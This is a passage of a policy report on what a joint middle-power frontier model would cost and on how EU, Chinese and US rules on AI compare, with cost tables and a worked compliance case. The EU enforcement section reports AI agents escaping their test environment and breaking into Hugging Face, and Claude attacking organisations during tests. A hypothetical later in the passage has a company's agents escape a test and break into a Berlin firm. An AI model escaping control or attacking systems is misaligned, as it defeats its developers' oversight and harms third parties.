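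So far, however, the two governments have negotiated their AI agreements directly, and none gives a third country a role in checking compliance. Britain's help in testing Fable 5 also did not protect British users in June. A broker needs both sides to tolerate its neutrality, which the new chip licences and the draft letter make less likely. The argument is more convincing for test methods and technical rules than for disputes over chips or weapons, because a small country's experts can do useful work on methods and rules without either power's permission.

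### The price of a joint frontier model

None of these routes gives a middle power a frontier model of its own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay published days after the June order, estimates what building one would take. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders of a joint project. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

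| Cost over four years | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing developers, their data and teams | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

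Leicht rounds the total to $500 billion and warns that only the order of magnitude is reliable. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. They would amount to roughly seven million H100-equivalents, or six sites the size of Colossus 2. They would also be nearly a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so the project would have to compete for supply with the world's richest buyers.

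Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is almost $2 billion a day, a figure we can use to compare the programmes in this section.

| Programme | Cost | Equivalent in days of the four companies' 2026 investment |
|---|---|---|
| India's AI strategy | $1.25 billion | Less than 1 |
| South Korea's frontier project, public money | $3.5 billion | 2 |
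| Cohere's funding target | About $5 billion | 3 |
| EU gigafactories, public and private money | About $35 billion | 18 |
| Brookings' joint effort, assuming $300 billion | $300 billion | 151 |
| Leicht's joint project | $500 billion | 252 |

Brookings calls for "several hundred billion dollars over several years" without giving an exact figure, so the $300 billion in the table is an assumption. Its proposal also has a different aim, as the money would go into AI for industry and public infrastructure. Brookings acknowledges that the European and national funds now available amount to tens of billions.

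Over four years, Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, or 17 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. He considers this comparison too pessimistic, because the companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, while a new developer could use almost all of its computing power for research in its first years. He instead compares the project with the computing power that one large American developer has already scheduled. But the Korean, Canadian and European programmes together would cover less than a tenth of his budget, even if their governments agreed to merge them.

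The project would face some problems that money could not solve. It would need chips from Nvidia, and Washington could block the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies in response, which would use up the leverage that countries such as the Netherlands now have. American developers might refuse to sell the coding agents that the project would need until it built its own. Members might leave the coalition if Washington offered them a better deal. Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well.

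A rough calculation suggests that the project would be hard to justify on economic grounds alone. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so the project would take 0.5 percent of their income each year. In the IMF's high case, Europe gains 4.4 percent after ten years from all uses of AI. If having to use models nine months behind the frontier forfeited a tenth of that gain, the loss would be 0.44 percent of income, and the project would cost more than it saved even if a cut-off were certain. An economic case would need much faster AI progress than the IMF assumed. Otherwise, the case has to rest on security, where a few months' lead can matter far more.

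### Import, build or adapt

In his essay, Anton Leicht favours importing American AI on negotiated terms for now, a subject he has also written about with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and others. He thinks that middle powers building their own frontier models together would be the only real answer if such models became decisive and Washington became unreliable, but he does not expect governments to pay for it. His essay is more divided than *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an introduction to an interview with him, which presents him as wanting middle powers to build these models together.

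Under such terms, a government would sign a framework agreement with several developers to obtain capabilities for its own use and set minimum conditions for their contracts with private companies, such as guaranteed supply and protection for sensitive data. Leicht considers the technology agreement between Britain and the United States the closest existing model, but it has stalled. A more basic weakness is that a developer can promise not to cut off a customer but must obey an export order from its own government. A framework agreement therefore offers real security only if Washington also accepts limits on such orders. The EU has asked for a guarantee of access but has not received one.

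Advocates of sovereign AI see that as the reason to own more of the technology. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in April that governments and companies needed an option between "the hyperscalers and the hegemon", meaning the giant cloud companies and the United States. The June order strengthened this argument. Leicht opposes settling for a national model somewhat behind the frontier, arguing that importing is cheaper if Washington leaves access open, and that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can no longer learn from them and its second-best model will not be enough.

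That reply doesn't account for short interruptions like the one in June. A tax office or a hospital could have kept working through those weeks with a six-month-old model if it had already tested one and had somewhere to run it. A company like Cohere or Mistral is easier to justify as this kind of reserve than as a future rival to Anthropic. Such a reserve, which Leicht also recommends, costs far less than $500 billion.

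A third group thinks ownership of the model matters less than how widely a country uses AI. Leicht and Ball take this view in their paper on adapting frontier AI, and Ding's history of earlier technologies supports it. This approach suits countries with strong industries and good public administration, and the money goes into training, data and electricity that remain useful whichever supplier wins. But wide use increases the damage if a supplier withdraws, so a country that follows this advice needs a reserve more than a country that hardly uses AI.

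Much of the disagreement is about the future. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, in Carnegie's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, organise their advice around four scenarios. Leicht's two conditions, how much the best model matters and how reliable access is, also produce four cases:

| | Access stays reliable | Access becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Older models are good enough** | Buy whatever is cheapest and spread its use | Keep open-weight models and domestic chips |
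| **The best model is decisive** | Import on negotiated terms | Build a joint frontier model or accept dependence |

In late 2026, most office work and public services seem to belong in the top row, since models a few months old can handle them well. Cyber defence is closer to the bottom row. Access has been reliable except for the June order and the limited release of a few models, but governments have no promise that this will last. Domestic chips and tested open models are useful in three of the four cases, and many middle powers can afford them, but they would not be enough in the bottom-right case.

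*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts something like that case if AI progress is fast, arguing that access to AI capabilities would then decide almost everything between states. A middle power could not safely wait for proof of this. A joint project would need about two years to reach the frontier by Leicht's timetable, and by then American developers might no longer sell it the AI agents it needed to start.

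## The EU, Chinese and US rules on AI

Governments that import AI still have to decide what suppliers may do on their territory, and few want to write the rules from scratch. They can copy from the EU, China or the United States, which regulate AI very differently. The EU has one law that covers nearly every use of AI. China has a series of narrower rules, mostly for services open to the public. The United States has no general federal law on AI, so several states have written their own laws.

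### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by the harm they could cause. It bans a few, such as social scoring, manipulative techniques and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, if the maker manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The Act adds no duties for most other AI software, such as spam filters.

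The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

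The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Suppliers may not offer systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the bans can also cover an ordinary image generator if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can easily and repeatedly get such material from it. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

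General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must document how it works, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model with 1 percent of that compute does not become one.

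A higher tier covers models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add models that were trained with less compute but are just as capable. The Commission says it is reviewing the threshold, and it has good reason to, since a fixed number covers more models as training runs grow.

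The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-source exemption does not apply in this tier. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model reached the threshold.

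### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or what counts as an acceptable risk. Those details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), which independent experts drafted with help from companies and civil society. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

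A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, explains which tiers the developer considers acceptable and describes the safeguards each one would need. The developer also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and writes a Model Report that justifies releasing it. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in the report.

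The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

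Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the company refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

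Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. Meta, which did not sign, has to design its own way and persuade the European Commission to accept it. Signing does not give a company a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would assume that it complies, although Georgetown University's CSET says it does. *Article 53*, in the Commission's edition, reserves that presumption for companies that follow official European standards, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

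### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. *Article 101* also allows it to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

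The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue fails. Limited staff may also make the office cautious. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

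The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked the largest developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. By then it also had a much harder case, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the model library Hugging Face. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests.

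On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

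*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can point to the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that developers must assess risks before release and that an escape during a test suggests they did so badly. *Recital 114* (European Commission edition), which helps courts interpret the Act, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release. The companies' argument would be strongest for a model they never released and weakest for one already on the European market when the test went wrong.

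### China's series of targeted rules

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online news and social media, and its rules reflect that background. Most apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, and the heaviest duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The generative AI rules therefore cover a public chatbot but not a much larger model that a laboratory trains for its own research.

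The CAC has added one set of rules after another as new products appeared:

| In force since | Rules | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithmic recommendations | File the algorithm and let users switch off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", such as face-swapping and voice cloning | Label the output and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Control content and training data, assess security and file the service |
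| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-made material | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Higher fines, and a new article on AI |
| July 2026 | Human-like interactive services | Protect users from dependence and emotional harm |

Filing began as a way to tell the CAC what an algorithm does, but for generative AI it works much more like a licence. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and a filing from services with influence over public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. The developer tests its model with large sets of questions and sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which runs its own tests and passes the file to the national office. A developer that launches before completing this process risks an order to shut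 down. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted filings for 346 generative AI services.

The same Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity, or that promotes terrorism, discrimination or obscenity. If a model produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and protect personal information, which are duties similar to those in EU rules.

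China's labelling rules go further than the EU's. A company that generates a video must put a visible notice in it and record its origin in the metadata. Platforms such as short-video apps must then check what users upload. They label a video as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI. These checks cover a gap in rules that bind only the company that generates a video, because someone else usually uploads it. But anyone can remove metadata, so the system mostly catches people who are not trying to deceive.

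The rules on human-like services apply to chatbots that act as friends, partners or other characters. The CAC's December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like agents that users had customised.

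China's amended Cybersecurity Law includes its first article on AI, which is mostly a statement of policy. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. The law's higher fines have more practical effect. A company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for violations with especially serious consequences. That is a small sum for Alibaba or ByteDance, which have more to fear from losing permission to run a service.

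### Why China has no single AI act

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The CAC and other ministries can issue measures themselves, whereas a national law must pass the legislature and is harder to revise. This makes narrow rules attractive for a technology that changes every few months. Regulators can also reuse existing systems, as they did when they extended the filing system from recommendation algorithms to chatbots.

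Economic policy probably matters as much. Beijing wants AI in every industry, and a general law could impose duties on factories and hospitals whose AI creates none of the political risks that worry the CAC. Existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already provide penalties. But China's AI rules leave gaps where no product has yet alarmed the authorities. They contain no equivalent of the EU's duty to assess whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon, although China's national guidance on AI safety discusses such dangers.

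### Washington's attempts to override state law

Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from passing their own. Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law, but this normally requires a statute, which Congress has refused to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

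President Trump then turned to his executive powers, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband subsidies from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection of EPIC, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law.

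The campaign has still influenced states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one that relies mainly on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House called a bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate even though a House committee had approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is himself a Republican. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

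In Congress, the main proposal now comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would still let them regulate the use of AI and protect children.

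On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed a federal "floor", under which more protective state laws would survive. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state had a short deadline but a narrow definition of an incident, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

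The industry argues for a single national law so that companies do not have to follow 50 different ones. Its trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, though the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia replied that states can test ideas for Congress and that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The industry's position is likely to weaken in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress.

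### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

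An outside auditor could still be useful, because auditors may find problems that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. How useful depends largely on who chooses the auditor and who reads the report. The federal government also has powers much stronger than the accord. Its export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline within hours. Developers in the United States face almost no federal duties in ordinary times but may face a sudden ban in an emergency.

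### The laws of California, New York and other states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has become the main American template for regulating frontier AI. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

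According to CalMatters, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for such risks and protects its models. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's uses and limits and the results of its risk assessments. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from models it uses internally. The law firm ZwillGen adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, and may not stop employees from reporting serious dangers.

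SB 53 makes the developer choose a safety standard, publish it and keep to it, rather than setting one that a model has to meet. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes false statements or breaks its own framework, but it cannot keep the model off the market. Because a detailed promise is easier to break than a vague one, a cautious developer has an incentive to keep its framework vague. Earlier proposals would also have required independent audits and a "kill switch", according to the law firm Steptoe. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the California Legislature's analysis. These summaries should make it easier to judge whether the incident reports are useful.

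New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to supervise them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 includes independent audits, which California left out, to check whether companies have kept their promises.

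Other state laws regulate the use of AI more than its development. Colorado's governor signed the replacement law in May 2026, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the industry had asked for a veto. The American approach therefore combines a narrow set of duties for a few frontier developers with a growing number of state rules for everyone else, and the two are not always consistent.

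### One model under all three systems

Suppose a Canadian company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release a chatbot based on it in France, California, New York and Shanghai on 1 March 2027. The training compute is 20 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and twice the American one. China's rules have no compute threshold, so the company would have the same duties there with a much smaller model.

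**In the EU**, the company knows when it plans the training run that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. If it has signed the Code and notifies the Commission on 1 October 2026, it must settle its safety framework by 29 October. It appoints a representative in the EU, prepares its documentation and copyright policy, tests the model and publishes a summary of the training data. It then gives the AI Office its Model Report by 1 March. If the report is late and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version and has until 22 March to submit the full one. It does not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can later demand access to the model or order its withdrawal.

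**In China**, the company can't count on a release date until it has permission. As a foreign supplier, it would probably work through a Chinese partner. It has to check its training data, test the model's answers, filter forbidden political content and complete the filing. It must also verify users' identities and label the model's output. If users can turn the chatbot into a virtual companion, the rules on human-like services also apply. The CAC might accept the model in two months or ask for changes that delay it past March, and the company may end up with a separate Chinese version.

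**In the United States**, the company publishes a framework and a report on the model for California, sends the state its summaries of internal risks, and registers with New York. It can take most of the text from the documents it wrote for the EU, although the public American version will leave out trade secrets. No federal statute requires it to do anything before the release, but the federal government may ask it to cooperate voluntarily, as it asked OpenAI in June.

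| | EU | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | Service to the public in China | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| Who sees the safety documents | AI Office | CAC | The public, and state offices for some of them |
| Approval before release | No | In practice, yes | No |
| Highest fine for this company | $60 million | About $1.4 million | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
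| Power to stop the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose that on 10 May 2027 the company's agents escape from a test and break into the servers of a firm in Berlin. Nobody is hurt, and the company finds out the same day. Under the Code it has until 15 May to tell the AI Office. In California the deadline would be 25 May, but the incident may not count. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers deception by a model outside a test designed to provoke it, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in without injuries might fit neither description. If it did count, the deadline in New York would be 13 May. China's generative AI rules have no category for an escaped model, although its general cybersecurity rules could apply if the agents had attacked a Chinese network.

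### What each offers as a template

The EU's rules are the most complete of the three. They cover the model and its uses, apply to foreign and open-source developers, and let a public authority test a model instead of relying on what its developer says. A country could adopt the procedures in the EU's Code of Practice without the rest of the AI Act, and developers that already follow them in Europe would face little extra cost.

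The EU's experience is also the best argument against copying the whole Act. The EU had to postpone the high-risk rules because neither the standards nor the authorities were ready, and a country with fewer specialists would struggle more. As three civil society groups point out in an open letter to EU leaders, the hardest duties still depend on developers' own statements. The AI Office does not yet have enough people to check many of those statements. A small country would also lack the EU's bargaining power.

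China's approach suits governments that want to act quickly on a particular problem. They can copy only the labelling rules, or only the protections for users of companion chatbots, and regulators can revise these rules as products change. Checks before release may also prevent harm that a fine could only punish afterwards. But the filing system gives officials wide discretion over what a model may say, and companies and users have little chance to challenge them in court. A government that copies the system gains a tool for censorship, even if its aim is safety. The system also does little about dangers from models the public never uses.

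California's law costs little to run and affects only a few very large companies. Because it requires these companies to publish their documents, researchers and governments elsewhere can read them without passing a similar law. A country that copied it would mostly receive reports that are already public, which is a reason not to copy it. The fines are tiny for such companies, and without independent audits, outsiders cannot be sure that the published documents are accurate. New York's faster reports and Illinois's audits address some of these weaknesses, but Congress could still replace all of these laws.

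For most countries, the choice of rules depends on whether they can examine a model themselves. A country without the staff to do so will gain more from incident reports and published safety frameworks than from a legal power to inspect models. It will still need its own rules for the use of AI in ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and medical care, because California's frontier law does not cover those decisions and the EU's rules for them are untested.

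## How one country's AI rules spread to others

Foreign AI rules can affect a country that never chose to copy them. If a developer changes its chatbot worldwide to satisfy the European Commission, users in Kenya get the changed version too. Rules also spread when a legislature borrows from a foreign law, when imported equipment comes with its maker's settings, and when a trading partner demands that a government drop a law.

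### Market access and the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the world through its market. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules worldwide because it suits them. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rules into law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local rivals to face the same costs. According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, EU lawmakers cited the effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly.

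Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes these effects from extraterritorial application, where EU law binds a foreign company. An American developer that documents its model for French customers is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto effect begins when the developer gives customers in Brazil the same documents.

Bradford's theory sets five conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others. The first is a large market, which the EU has with 450 million consumers. Most leading American developers have signed its Code of Practice, but a company can also keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models in 2024.

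The second condition is the capacity to enforce the rules. The Commission's unit for evaluating models is small, but it can pay for outside expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter notes that the unit may commission independent evaluations, and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has a contract to help it assess the risk of people losing control of such models.

Third, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argued that lobbying and the global AI race had put the Act's rollout on hold and reversed the effect. The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk uses, but it began enforcing those for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026.

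AI best fits the fourth condition, that the targets of the rules cannot move away. An investor can avoid a financial rule by shifting money from Paris to Singapore, but the Act still applies to a developer that moves its headquarters there, because its French users are still in France.

The fifth condition, that a company cannot easily split its product by market, is the most disputed. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected that it would mainly be large American firms that applied EU rules worldwide, to their high-risk systems. Nobody can test that forecast yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The debate has moved to general-purpose models, which the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not cover.

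### When a company applies one rule everywhere

A company facing a strict EU rule can apply it worldwide or keep a separate version for the EU. It will choose one version for everyone if:

cost of keeping separate versions > profit lost elsewhere by applying the rule worldwide

The answer depends on which part of the product the rule affects. The figures below are invented.

| EU requirement | Cost of separate versions, $ million a year | Profit lost elsewhere, $ million a year | Cheaper choice |
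|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model without certain dangerous knowledge | 200 | 60 | One model for the world |
| Block risky requests with a filter | 5 | 60 | Filter in the EU only |
| Give business customers detailed documents | 2 | 10 | Documents in the EU only |

The first rule spreads because a second model is expensive to train, test and run. Using the filter abroad would lose the company just as many sales, but the filter is a separate program that can check which country a user is in, so the company can apply it only where the rule requires it. Market size also matters, because a company that earned only $40 million a year in the EU would do better to leave than to accept either cost in the first row.

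In an April 2026 essay that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Harvard researcher Joel Christoph argued that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that companies can meet one country's rules without applying them everywhere. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to maintain a weaker set for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies by country. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if it specifies them early enough.

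Iradukunda (2025), of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, argues that the Code of Practice already works this way. She reasons that all the Code's safety measures operate on the model, and that adapting a model to each market is so expensive that the Code becomes the global baseline for companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues also cite her account.

This goes a little too far, since the Code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among its possible safeguards, and a company can use those in some countries and not others. Her argument is stronger for tests before release, because there is only one model to test. A developer that finds a danger while preparing a report for the EU will know about it wherever it releases the model, though EU law does not stop it from releasing the model elsewhere despite the danger.

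Companies could still use the reports they prepare for the EU in other countries. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that they will do so if other regulators accept them. If five regulators each required a separate $3 million report, a company would spend $15 million, so a single report that satisfied all five would save money even if it cost $6 million. That report would have to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, what methods they used and which hazards they covered, so that a Japanese official, for example, could judge whether the tests were good enough for Japan.

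Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because those building their own industry may prefer to develop local testing. It also requires clear EU rules. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) found in September that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear. Companies that have to guess build separate systems for each jurisdiction, which are expensive to merge later.

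It is hard to tell how much the EU has changed companies' behaviour so far. CSET suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape what the world expects of frontier developers. But Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Code existed, so their worldwide use of such frameworks is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a developer added for the Commission and then kept for its American users.

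### Copying the text into national law

Copying by legislatures is easier to observe. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that countries copied the GDPR and the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, but that few have followed the AI Act. It cites Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's, and draft laws in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Several AI laws in Asia have taken effect since then.

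| | Status | Similar to the EU's Act | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" uses and for very large models | No list of banned uses, and very low fines |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels, banned practices, checks on high-risk systems | Three risk levels, with state support for industry in the same law |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels and bans on manipulation and social scoring | Much shorter, with no separate tier for the most capable models |
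| Japan | In force since 2025 | Very little | Promotes AI and contains no fines |
| Brazil | Bill, still in committee on 30 July 2026 | Banned uses, high-risk duties, incident reports | Leaves the deadline for incident reports to regulators |

South Korea's Framework Act is the most important case because Schwab and colleagues find that South Korea is the only jurisdiction in their sample, apart from the EU, that has written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act requires companies to assess and manage risks, and a decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test for the severity of its risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls into the EU's strictest tier, but the Korean duties don't apply to it.

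Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. California later used the same number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold it made known is still used in Korea and California.

The Korean law also lacks a duty to report serious incidents. Only voluntary guidelines for the financial sector include one, although in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might add one for the largest models. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a company like OpenAI or Google. The government has also promised not to impose any fines in the first year. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

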